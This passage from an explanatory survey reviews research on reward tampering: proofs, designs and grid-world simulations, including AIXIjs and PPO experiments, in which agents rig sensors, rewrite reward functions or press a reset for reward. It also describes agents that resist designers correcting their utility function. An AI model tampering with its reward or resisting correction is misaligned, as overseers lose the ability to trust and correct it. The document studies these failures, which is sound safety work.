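All of these results assume an agent that chooses its actions by the reward it expects. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner objects that training with rewards need not produce such an agent. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, a reward optimizer trained to eat pizza would rather receive the reward and leave the pizza than eat the pizza and receive nothing. Turner doubts that even very capable trained systems will be reward optimizers.

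His reason lies in what the reward does during training. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods that his argument covers, a neural network with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in situation $s$. After the network has acted and the training program has recorded a reward $r$, the program adjusts the parameters:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

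The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The reward $r$ only scales the change, and the network doesn't have to receive it as an input or represent it. If the network eats pizza and the training program records a high reward, it becomes more likely to eat pizza in similar situations. If it never tampers with the reward during training, no update directly reinforces tampering. The AIXI agent, by contrast, chooses its actions to maximise expected reward.

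In a note added in September 2023, Turner limits his essay to methods of this kind, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a model of the world. The essay does not apply to AIXI, or to any machine that learns to predict its reward and searches for the actions with the highest prediction. His objection is therefore about how many real systems Ring and Orseau's derivations describe, and it does not show that the derivations are wrong.

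Cohen's reply, in the Hear This Idea interview, avoids the word "reward". He imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it has to work out during each game what counts as success, so it must treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. Some physical process produces that observation, and the agent may be able to interfere with that process. He describes a system that "just wants to win at chess" as a reward maximiser with an enormous bias towards the hypothesis that reward comes from winning. He thinks the two descriptions are equivalent, but that his makes it easier to ask where such a bias would come from. He also doubts that any system could collect far more reward than a person unless it was trying to.

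The interviewer raised human evolution as a counterexample. Natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and acts only on lives people have actually lived. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training program with a model of the world could test a policy on imagined cases like this and correct it in advance. He allowed that a weak training process, with long gaps between updates, might never produce anything that maximises reward. He is therefore predicting that training methods will improve, and evidence about trained systems could show that he is wrong.

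Whether the system is still learning also matters. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes agents whose training stops before deployment from continual learners such as people. Once training stops, an agent no longer adjusts its goals to feedback and only chooses actions that serve them. Cohen's video-game player has to keep discovering its goal while it acts, so his argument applies most directly to continual learners. He expects systems that receive no reward after deployment to be less useful in some settings, which would give developers a reason to build systems that do.

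Ring and Orseau's threshold applies to any agent that plans to maximize expected reward, whether engineers designed it to do so or training happened to produce it. Such an agent will leave the pizza and take the reward once it considers a way of doing so likely enough to work. The threshold does not apply to a network that training has left with a fixed preference for pizza, because expected reward plays no part in that network's choices.

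## Proofs about designs meant to remove the incentive to tamper

The owner of an agent that plans to maximise expected reward could isolate or encrypt the machinery that produces the reward, but Everitt and colleagues don't expect such defences to hold as agents become more capable. Researchers have therefore looked for agents that would gain nothing by tampering. The designs below let the agent plan as well as it can but change its goal, so that it no longer aims for a high number on the reward channel.

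### Valuing the world in the agent's model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) starts with an example about Hibbard's own dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he concludes that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He bases this on his mental model of the house, not on what he sees at that moment. Watching a film in the evening will change what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs, because he knows that films are make-believe. Hibbard proposes that artificial agents should evaluate their situation in the same way.

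The agent does this in two steps. Given its history $h$ of actions and observations, it looks for the single program $q_0$ that best explains that history, with a preference for short programs:

$$q_0 = \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

AIXI keeps every deterministic program that fits its experience. Hibbard's agent keeps only one, but that program can contain chance events. The agent then calculates its utility from what the program implies about the world:

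$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

Here $z$ is a possible history of the program's internal states, which the agent does not observe. The agent averages over these histories, weighting each by its probability.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the world contains a variable, like a switch, that keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent sees the switch through a sensor, and it can also replace the sensor's reading with any value it likes. It gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly guesses the switch's next position. If it watches the switch, it knows the answer three times out of four and has an even chance the fourth time, for an average of 0.875. If it fakes the reading, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. An agent that valued the reading itself would fake it, because it could set the reading to match its guess and get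 1 every time.

The agent can also value a part of the world that no sensor shows. In Hibbard's other example, three on-off variables drive one another in a repeating pattern, with a 1% chance at each step that the pattern slips. The agent sees two of them and has to guess the third. With real readings, it can always work out the third variable, which copies the previous value of one that the agent sees. With fake readings, it has only its model to go on, and the slips accumulate. The rules of the example imply that after 100 steps of this, its guess is right only about 66% of the time. Hibbard proves that an agent that has learned the correct model will not fake its readings.

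In both examples the agent does not tamper with its sensors because it needs accurate information. It would not have this reason in a deterministic world that it had already learned perfectly. Faking the readings would then do it no harm, although it would still gain nothing. Hibbard acknowledges that he has two examples and no proof for a broad class of agents.

In a more general argument, Everitt and Hutter divide each state of the world into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and the condition of the agent's sensors. If the utility function depends only on the inner state, the condition of the sensors does not enter into the expected utility, and the agent has no reason to tamper with them as an end in itself. But they also construct a utility function over states of the world whose value is whatever the tampered sensor shows, and an agent with that function would tamper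 at once. Designers therefore have to separate the sensors from the rest of the world, in addition to defining utility over states.

### Finding the valued thing in a learned model

This separation is hard to make in advance because the agent has to learn its model. When the designers write the utility function, the model contains nothing the function could refer to. Hibbard proposes that the designers write a specification, which could include text, images or recordings, and that software later match it to a structure in the model. His example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent begins with a training utility that makes it learn about its world, and switches to its real goal once the model is accurate enough.

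The specification might match several things, or it might match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard concedes that his method cannot work in an arbitrary environment, but he expects it to work in the physical world, which designers already know a great deal about. Everitt and Hutter are less optimistic about models such as neural networks, whose internal states are hard to interpret. A match to the wrong thing would be worse than no match. In Cohen's thought experiment, a specification meant for the number on the magic box might match the number in the camera's image. The agent would then have a strong incentive to hold a sheet of paper up to the camera, even though its utility function is model-based.

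The agent also stores the model in its own memory, where it might write that John Smith is healthy. Hibbard proves that an agent that can choose a new policy with every action will keep the one it has. It would switch only if a new policy scored strictly higher by the present utility function, and the present policy already chooses the best continuation. He assumes that the environment can neither read nor change the agent's program. His proof covers changes to the utility function. He treats the model differently, because the agent cannot judge a better model by looking ahead with the old one and so has to learn the model from its past. Later work on reward functions took up the separate question of whether the agent might have an incentive to corrupt that learning.

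In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard restates the proposal and stresses that such a utility must depend on the agent's entire history, because the model does. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (2015), he considers agents that learn a model of their own value calculations and proposes a safeguard within that framework against corrupting the source of reward.

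### Reward as evidence about an unknown goal

An owner can reward good results without being able to define them. Everitt and Hutter tried to keep this practical advantage of rewards over specifications in a design they call value reinforcement learning. They assume a true utility function that the agent doesn't know. A principal, such as a chess judge, looks at the state of the world and gives the reward that this function assigns to it. The agent's sensors, which the agent may have altered, turn this reward into the observed reward $r$. The agent aims for a state with high true utility and treats $r$ only as evidence about that utility.

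The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that it will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, whatever the cause. $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function. The second set also implies a prediction about rewards, because the probability that $s$ deserves the reward $r$ is the total weight of the functions that assign it that value:

$$C(r \mid s) = \sum_{u\,:\,u(s)=r} C(u)$$

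Everitt and Hutter assume that the two predictions agree in every state in which the sensors work, which they call the consistency assumption. If the agent has rigged its sensor to show the maximum reward, the predictions differ, because the agent is almost certain that it will observe the maximum but much less certain that the state is worth that much.

Treating reward as evidence about the correct utility function is not enough to prevent tampering, as Everitt and Hutter's chess example shows. The agent can make a neutral move or a losing move. It gives a probability of 2/3 to the correct function, which assigns −1 to losing, and 1/3 to a mistaken one, which assigns +1. Both assign 0 to the neutral move. Suppose the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to show +1. Only the mistaken function fits a reward of +1 for losing, so the agent becomes certain that this function is the correct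 one and values the loss at +1. It therefore prefers losing to the neutral move. Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further restriction, such an agent always ranks its actions as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

They therefore restrict the agent to actions after which the two predictions agree, for every possible reward and every state the action might lead to. Losing with a rigged sensor fails this test, because the agent expects to observe +1 with certainty but thinks that the loss deserves +1 with a probability of only 1/3. Losing with an honest sensor passes, but its value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent makes the neutral move. In general, the value of any permitted action $a$ reduces to

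$$V(a) = \sum_{s,\,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

where $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s$. The observed reward no longer appears in the formula.

The restriction stops the agent from choosing actions to push its own beliefs in a particular direction, but still lets it learn from the rewards it receives. Similarly, a person should become more confident that there is milk in the fridge after seeing it, but not after merely deciding to open the door. The designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering or work out from the model which states involve a faulty sensor.

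The test lets some faulty sensors through. A sensor stuck at 0 passes after the neutral move, because both utility functions predict 0 there. Everitt and Hutter list it as permitted after the losing move too, but their definition excludes it there. They accept such sensors because the agent gains nothing from them, and they assume sensors rarely break this way by accident.

### The experiment with twenty states

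Everitt and Hutter also tested the design in a small program. The world had 20 states, which combined five inner states with four sensor conditions. The sensor could work properly, reverse the sign of every reward, always show −3 or always show 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, and there were 10 candidate utility functions. The agent could go directly to any state.

The ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor showed 3. The restricted agent first had to work out $C$ from $B$, using states in which the experimenters guaranteed that the sensor worked. Each such state gave seven equations, one for each possible reward, and there were 10 unknown probabilities. Two well-chosen states were enough to recover $C$ with high precision. With most settings of the program, the test then allowed the agent to choose only states in which the sensor worked.

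The experiment confirms that the calculation works when an agent already has accurate predictions and the designers can vouch for two states. It does not show how an agent that learns as it acts would acquire consistent beliefs. The theory covers only one action followed by one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how well the design would work if the two predictions agreed only approximately.

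A more serious difficulty arises if the candidate functions include one that equates a state's true utility with whatever the sensor shows. This function fits every reward the agent could observe, whether or not the sensor is accurate, so no experience counts against it. It is Cohen's proximal hypothesis expressed as a utility function. Everitt and Hutter suggest excluding such functions, which again requires designers to separate the world from the sensors. They also consider functions that add up value in the same way over all parts of the world, for example by counting every place where a happy person lives. The sensors would occupy only a small part of such a world, so altering them would change the total very little.

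Without the restriction, an agent that maximised the last formula directly with fixed beliefs about the utility function would never learn anything about its goal. If it updated those beliefs after each reward, its goal would change slightly at each step, and it would have a reason to stop its later self from learning. Any design in which the goal can change has to deal with this problem.

### Judging future plans by the present reward function

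In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. As with the cleaning robot that could rewrite its reward function, whether the agent types the command depends on which function it uses to score its future. It also depends on how the agent predicts its own later actions.

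| Agent | Function that scores the future | Later actions it predicts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in force at the time | Those in its present plan | Replaces its function |
| Ignorant | The present one | Those in its present plan | Has no preference, and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | The present one | Those its later self would really choose | Makes only harmless changes |

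The ignorant agent expects to keep playing good chess after the change, so it sees no harm in it. The realistic agent predicts that a later self that gets 1 for every move will have no reason to play well and will lose games. Its present function gives losses a low score, so the agent does not change the function.

Everitt and his co-authors prove that every later version of a realistic agent will still choose the best available actions as judged by the original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. They assume that making a change does not itself affect the agent's utility or the percepts it expects. Their model lets the agent change its policy or utility function in any way at any time, which is more than a real machine could do and makes the result stronger. Hibbard had shown only that one of the best policies leaves itself unchanged, whereas their theorem covers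 all of them.

The realistic agent protects its function from changes by its designers as well as by itself. If the designers made a mistake in the original function, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it. It may also modify itself to stop exploring, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility. These problems led researchers to look for agents that would neither tamper with their reward function nor defend it.

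### Reading an incentive off a diagram

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to compare such agents. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for a reward that the agent tries to maximise, and a circle for anything else. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides, and any other arrow means that one thing can affect another. The agent might have an incentive to influence an item $X$ if a path along the arrows leads from a decision to $X$ and from there to a reward.

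If there is no such route, the agent has no incentive to influence $X$. If there is one, the diagram doesn't settle whether the agent has an incentive, because an arrow permits an effect but does not guarantee it. When every route from $X$ to a reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only possible reason to influence $X$ is to make it more informative.

Let $A_t$ be the action at time $t$, $S_t$ the state of the world, $\Theta_t$ the reward function then in force, and $R_t$ the reward. The diagram for an ordinary reward maximiser contains the route

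$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

so this agent may have an incentive to change its next reward function. Now suppose that at time 1 the agent scores all future states with $\Theta_1$. Its action comes too late to change $\Theta_1$, and the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to the reward disappears. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation and trace it to Schmidhuber. One longer route remains:

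$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

The agent's next reward function influences its next action, which affects a state that its current reward function will score. The agent therefore has a reason to preserve its current reward function, as the realistic chess player does.

Designers can remove this route too by having the agent plan as if it would choose all its later actions by its current reward function, though it will actually use whatever function is in force at the time. Its plans are therefore sometimes wrong, but no route leads from its action through a future reward function to a reward it cares about, so it has no incentive to tamper with the function or to prevent a correction.

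On the grid where the reward function wrongly favours rocks until the agent visits the user, the agent that preserves its function avoids the user, leaves the settings unchanged and gathers rocks. The agent that ignores future changes does not try to avoid the user, so its function is corrected and it gathers diamonds. It plans in essentially the same way as the ignorant agent in the 2016 paper. Ignoring changes is a weakness if an accident might damage the function, but an advantage if someone needs to correct it. Everitt and colleagues leave the choice between the two kinds of agent to the designers. They report analyses suggesting that two standard learning methods already differ in this respect, with some variants of SARSA tending to preserve the function and Q-learning tending to ignore changes.

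These results depend on the designers being right to leave certain arrows out of the diagram. The most important assumption is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If Omega inspects a robot's memory before trading with it, the robot might rewrite its reward function to look more cooperative, even if it scores the future by its present one. For an agent that plans for changes to its reward function, the function must also provide no information about how the world will respond. If the agent could learn something useful from the user's reaction to a changed function, it could have a reason to change the function just to see the reaction.

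An agent that ignores future corrections can't prepare for them. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider agents that try to learn what the user wants and treat the user's corrections as data. Under similar assumptions, such an agent gains only by making the data more informative. This may still be unpleasant for the user, since a forceful interrogation can be informative. Another version of the agent maximises the reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed some harmless fixed policy, such as going to the user and staying there.

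### Protecting the input as well

An agent that judges the future by its present reward function can still feed that function false information. On the grid where the agent can cover its view with fake diamonds, its action can change how the sensors represent the world, which changes the observation and then the reward. Keeping the function fixed doesn't prevent this, because the unaltered function gives full reward for fake diamonds. Everitt and his three co-authors note the same gap in their theorem, which shows that the realistic chess player will not change its own utility function, but not that it won't alter the chess program to report wins.

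In principle, a reward function that depends on the agent's whole history can close this gap. If a fixed sequence of moves performs the task, the function can reward the agent only if its moves so far match that sequence. On the grid, the agent would have to take one step up and one step right, then stop. But designers who knew the right moves could program them directly, without using a reward.

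Everitt and colleagues consider a more useful option based on Hibbard's idea, in which the reward function scores the agent's beliefs, so a diamond that the agent knows to be fake earns nothing. But the reward then depends on how the agent's model encodes those beliefs, which further training can change. Suppose the model represents 90% confidence that a room is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and the reward is the first number. If training reverses the order, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9), and the agent gets more reward when it believes the room is dirty.

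The agent can again either preserve its model or ignore future changes to it. If it ignores them, its diagram has no path from its actions through a future model to its reward. This answers the question Hibbard's proof left open, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, since the agent could otherwise look for beliefs that the function misinterprets. The observations must also sometimes show whether the agent has done its task. The grid meets this condition because the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it at any time by adding a fifth fake picture, which removes all the fake pictures.

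### When the reward may be false

A reward function can also be wrong in ways that the agent didn't cause, and the agent then has to work out which rewards to trust. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give each state $s$ a true reward $\dot R(s)$ and an observed reward

$$\hat R(s) = c_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

where $c_s$ represents whatever corrupts the reward in that state, such as a software bug, a deceived supervisor or a hijacked sensor. One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. They measure an agent's performance by its regret, the amount of true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew everything from the start.

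Their first result is that no agent can do well if any kind of corruption is possible. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes cakes. These readings might both be correct or both be reversed. The robot observes the same things in either case, so it behaves the same way. If it spends $x$ of its 100 steps in the shower, it loses $100 - x$ if the readings are correct and $x$ if they are reversed. At least one of these losses is 50 or more, and no policy can lose more than 100. Everitt and colleagues prove in general that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

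They then make the problem much easier by assuming that some states, such as those in the laboratory, are guaranteed to be free of corruption, and that only a few of the others are corrupt. The agent can also reach every state, stay wherever it likes, and find plenty of states with a high true reward. They consider one agent that maximises the observed reward and another that uses it only as evidence about the true reward. Even with two corrupt states, both agents fail almost completely in some cases they construct. If there are 10 states outside the guaranteed area, the average regret approaches 0.9 per step.

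The second agent fails because it lacks data, not because it has the wrong goal. Even after seeing every reward, it cannot tell whether the state it prefers is corrupt, and in the worst case it is. Everitt and Hutter's value-learning agent avoided this problem only because its designers could vouch for enough states to determine what the rewards meant.

### Feedback about other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot receives information about the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, where the sensor doesn't work. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive a report about another state's reward. For example, a person could evaluate the robot's time in the shower while the robot is in the kitchen. The robot might also learn from stories or from watching what people choose.

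Suppose the kitchen and the shower each have a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the robot's sensor. With ordinary feedback, the robot observes 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. These true rewards are correct if neither reading is corrupt, but both rewards are 0 if the shower's reading is false, and both are 1 if the kitchen's is false. The robot can't tell which case it is in. With decoupled feedback, the robot observes in both places that the kitchen's reward is 0 and the shower's is 1. If either value were wrong, both places would have to be corrupt, which the assumption rules out, so the robot can be certain of both rewards.

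The general condition is similar. Let $q$ be the largest possible number of corrupt states. For every state, the agent must be able to learn that state's reward either from a state that is guaranteed to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. If $q$ is 2, five reports contain at most two false ones, so a majority vote gives the right answer. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can then learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time, and that the average regret of the agent that seeks true reward falls to zero in the long run.

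This proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state the report concerns. This is plausible for faulty sensors, but a supervisor who always overrates the shower would give the same wrong report everywhere, and a majority vote would confirm it. The proof also assumes that the agent can leave every state, which may not be true of a robot that has locked its owner out. Its time limit is very generous, at about 49 million steps for a world with 10 states, four actions and a longest expected trip of three steps. A sensible agent would probably need far fewer.

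Everitt and colleagues also examine agents that deliberately optimise less hard by choosing partly at random. This can help when high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, because a random choice among states that look good will usually be sound.

### If the reward function is inside the agent

In a robot like Hutter's, the reward function, the model of the world and the planning program might all share one memory. Of these designs, scoring the future by the present reward function suits such a robot best, since Schmidhuber devised it for machines that can rewrite any part of their own code. The design still needs the reward function to be private, and others may be able to read the robot's memory because it is a physical object. The design also doesn't stop the robot from jamming its battery gauge, unless the function scores the robot's beliefs about the charge.

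Hibbard's design applies to a robot that values something beyond its sensors. The charge in its battery qualifies, even though it is inside the robot's body, so a robot that values the charge gains nothing by jamming the gauge. A reward for curiosity is different, because damaging the compressor and then repairing it really changes the quantity that the reward measures. An accurate model of the world therefore gives the agent no reason to avoid doing this.

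Value reinforcement learning could treat a circuit inside the robot as the principal. But its test for permitted actions compares two sets of beliefs in the robot's memory, and the proof takes both sets as given. If the robot could edit these beliefs, it might make the two sets agree whatever action it took. Everitt and Hutter leave self-modification to the companion paper, so their design would have to be combined with planning by the present function.

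Putting the reward function inside the robot weakens decoupled feedback the most, because the function then moves with the robot. Once the robot has rewritten the function, its reports in the kitchen and the laboratory are as false as those in the shower, and the number of corrupt states is no longer small. Internal signals such as hunger or low charge also describe only the body's present condition, not what the robot would need somewhere else. The robot would need reports from a source it doesn't carry, such as a teacher in another room.

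## Simulations: planning and learning agents offered a way to tamper

The proofs about tampering mostly concern agents that no computer could run, or agents with more information about their world than a real machine would have. Researchers have built small agents that can run, put them in simple grid worlds and given them a way to tamper with their reward. Some are planners, which search a model of the world for the actions with the highest expected reward, much as AIXI does. Others are learners, which have no such model and gradually come to repeat actions that have led to reward. Both kinds can neglect their task, but for different reasons.

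### The blue tile

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes a set of small AIXI-like agents that run in a web browser. In the usual set-up, an agent walks around a 10-by-10 maze that contains one reward dispenser. It loses 1 point for each move and has a 75% chance of gaining 100 for each cycle it spends on the dispenser. The agent knows the maze's layout but not where the dispenser is. It weighs at most 100 hypotheses about the location, one for each tile, whereas AIXI weighs every program.

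The AIXI equation requires working through every possible future. The agent can't do that, so it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out a limited number of simulated futures and spends more of them on the actions that have looked best so far. Aslanides usually allowed 600 simulated futures per decision, each six cycles long. This is the agent's planning horizon, and it ignores anything beyond it. With five possible actions per cycle, there are 15,625 sequences of six actions, so the search covers only a small fraction of them.

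In the wireheading demonstration, the maze also contains a blue tile. Once the agent steps on it, the program replaces the reward in every later percept with the largest whole number JavaScript can safely store, about 9 quadrillion. The agent looks for the dispenser as usual until the blue tile is within six steps, then goes straight to the tile. After that, every action earns the same maximum reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another and does nothing useful. Everitt and Hutter's ordinary reward maximiser made the same kind of choice in their world of 20 states.

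The rewards in the demonstration heavily favor tampering. An agent that stood on the dispenser for all 200 cycles of a run would earn about 15,000 points on average, and a single cycle after reaching the blue tile earns about 600 billion times that total. A planner would head for the tile even if it estimated only a one-in-a-billion chance that the tile would work. Nothing in the maze can undo the change, so the agent has nothing to protect afterward, whereas Hutter's robot would have to keep its battery charged and its owner away from the switch.

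The agent also doesn't have to discover how to tamper. It heads for the tile before ever stepping on it, so its model must already include the tile's effect. Ring and Orseau similarly assumed that their agents already knew about the delusion box. A simulation like this can confirm that a planner with limited computing power will find and take a shortcut in its model, but it can't show whether an agent would work out for itself that its reward depends on a device it could reach. Cohen's argument about the camera is meant to supply that step.

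### Four kinds of tampering on one grid

Majha and colleagues adapted AIXIjs to simulate four of the six kinds of tampering in their classification. They kept the original tile, which overwrites the reward signal, and added three more. One changes the reward function so that every state gives the maximum reward. Another replaces all later observations with a view in which dispensers surround the agent. The third changes the observation function so that every location looks like a dispenser. When the reward depends on what the agent observes, these imaginary dispensers give as much reward as real ones.

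The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20 tiles. Agents tampered in all four versions, but not in every run, because their limited computing power sometimes kept them from finding the opportunity. Majha and colleagues observed that the agents tampered consistently once the planning horizon was long enough. They don't report how long that was, how many runs they made, or how often agents with shorter horizons tampered. Their simulations therefore show that each kind of tampering can occur in such a program, but not how often.

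A longer horizon makes planning much harder, since there are about 244 million sequences of 12 actions. Aslanides found that lengthening the horizon alone did little to improve an agent's performance in the ordinary maze. It probably makes more difference when a tile has an enormous reward, because a single imagined future that crosses the tile can outweigh all the others. The size of the reward may therefore explain part of what Majha and colleagues attribute to the horizon.

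The planner treats all four tiles as places that lead to more reward, and the difference between changing a signal and changing a function exists only in the program's code. A tile that changes only the observations of an agent whose reward arrives in the percept would be a harder test of the causal graphs, because the agent should ignore it, but Majha and colleagues report no such test.

### A reward with a ceiling

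In the AIXIjs maze, tampering yields far more reward than the task does. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) studies a world in which tampering yields less. It uses the DoorKey task from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for reinforcement learning experiments. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid within 640 steps, and it sees only a 7-by-7 patch of the grid at a time. Reaching the goal at step $t$ earns a reward of $1 - 0.9\,t/640$, so a quick solution earns almost 1, and failure earns 0.

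Metoyer added a homeostatic reward, which rewards the agent for reducing its own needs. The agent has three needs, which are to see new views, to pick something up and to open a door. Each starts at 0.5 and grows slightly at every step, up to a limit of 1. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1. Picking up an object, or changing whether a door is open or locked, reduces the corresponding need to 0. The drive $D$ is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the reward at each step is the fall in $D$. An agent that could pick up the key at once would receive a reward of about 0.25.

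The agent has seven actions. The seventh normally does nothing, but in the tampering runs it resets all three needs to 0. An agent that takes this action on the first step earns the full 0.75 without exploring or using the key or door. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the agent tampers with the input to its reward function, because the reset changes the needs that the function reads but not the function itself.

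The reset looks like an endless supply of reward, but it isn't one. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the rewards from the needs add up to

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \cdots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T$$

Every drive between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to the starting drive minus the final drive. The final drive can't be negative, so the total can't exceed the starting drive of 0.75. This limit also applies to an agent that tampers, because pressing the reset sets the drive to 0, which is an ordinary value. For example, the agent might press it on the first step and again after 16 steps, when each need has grown by 1/160 per step to 0.1. The second press earns 0.03, which is exactly what the agent lost while the needs were growing.

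Metoyer's agents discount later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. Their total discounted reward is then the starting drive minus a weighted sum of the later drives, as with Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward. No drive can be negative, so the total still cannot exceed 0.75.

An agent that never reaches the goal gets nothing from the task, so 0.75 is also the most it can earn altogether. Without discounting, an agent that pressed the reset once and then reached the goal at step 18 would earn about 1.7, with 0.75 from the reset and about 0.97 from the task, less a few hundredths for the needs that grew back. Metoyer checked 200 DoorKey layouts at the two growth rates used in the tampering runs. Even with discounting, the best of a few simple solutions earned at least 1.46 on every layout.

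Metoyer also computed the best policy exactly for a smaller grid with only two of the needs. At the slower rate of growth, this policy tampers once, by pressing the reset on the first step, and still reaches the goal in 12 steps. The press adds only 0.012 to its total, because picking up the key and opening the door would have relieved the same needs anyway.

### What the learner did

Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method for training a neural network with rewards. Like REINFORCE, PPO makes an action more likely if the reward that followed was high. It compares that reward with what the network had predicted, and the difference is called the advantage. It also limits how far each update can change the network's behaviour. Many versions of PPO, including the one used in most of Metoyer's runs, rescale the advantages in each small batch of data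 to a standard size before updating the network.

Each run lasted 2 million steps. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent's success rate averaged at least 90% over the last tenth of training. A second task, KeyCorridor, requires the agent to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball.

| Task | Growth of each need per step | Advantages rescaled | Solved with the reset | Solved without it |
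|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | yes | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | no | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | yes | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | no | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | yes | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset and 71 of 80 without it. In DoorKey with rescaling, agents that received only the task reward solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, so an internal reward that the agent could satisfy by itself was worse than no internal reward. Without rescaling, agents that received only the task reward never solved the task, so those runs can't show which was worse.

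The agents that failed stayed close to random in their behaviour and did not settle into pressing the reset over and over. Entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, is 1.95 when all seven actions are equally likely. At the end of training, median entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four DoorKey settings with the reset, and between 0.07 and 1.14 in the matching runs without it. An agent acting at random would press the reset on about 14% of its steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6% to 10% of steps at the slower rate of growth and on 19% to 27% at the faster rate.

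The agents collected their reward by tampering instead of solving the task. They picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%, and most episodes ran almost to the time limit. Metoyer calls this "wireheading", but the word is slightly misleading because a random agent would also press the reset about 91 times in 640 steps. Metoyer also gives a more cautious description, in which PPO fails to learn the task and adjusts how often it presses the reset to how fast the needs grow.

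All but one of the 80 DoorKey runs with the reset reached the goal at least once, and the median run first reached it after about 27,000 steps, early in training. Of the 77 runs that reached the goal but still ended in failure, only 7 had begun to learn the task and then got worse. The other 70 reached the goal by accident and never learned to do it again.

Metoyer's explanation, which the experiments do not test, is that an almost random agent already does well because it presses the reset often enough to keep its needs near zero. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they collected 93% to 96% of the ceiling. Each press is rewarded immediately, while the reward for reaching the goal is rare, so most of PPO's training signal concerns when to press. Rescaling might make this worse, because the frequent small rewards help set the scale PPO applies to the rare large one.

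The formula for the drive suggests another partial cause. Without the reset, picking up the key early earns about 0.25, which helps guide the agent towards the door and the goal. If frequent presses have kept the need at 0.1, picking up the key earns only 0.01. Losing this guidance can't be the whole explanation, though, because agents that never had it solved 11 of 20 runs.

These failures are therefore almost the reverse of those in AIXIjs, where tampering earns the most reward and a planner with a longer horizon tampers more reliably. In Metoyer's world, solving the task earns the most, so a better optimiser would solve it. Causal diagrams like those Everitt and colleagues use describe what an agent has an incentive to do, but they can't be used to predict that a learner will fall short of its best policy. Turner, whose essay covers PPO among other methods, points out that training reinforces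 only what an agent actually does. In Metoyer's world, the reset was one of seven actions and always available, so even an untrained agent used it.

Metoyer found a related failure that involves no tampering. When the needs grew quickly, some agents without the reset kept picking up the key and dropping it, because each pickup relieved a need. With rescaled advantages, this happened in none of the 20 DoorKey runs at a growth rate of 1/160, 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. It was also a poor strategy. At a still faster rate, the agents that did it received less than −1 per episode from their needs, because the other two needs stayed close to their maximum. The behaviour disappeared when Metoyer turned rescaling off, and it did not last in KeyCorridor.

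### Charging for the reset

Metoyer then charged the agents a fixed price for each press, in DoorKey with the slower rate of growth and rescaled advantages.

| Cost per press | Solved | Share of steps spent pressing (median) | Average success over all of training |
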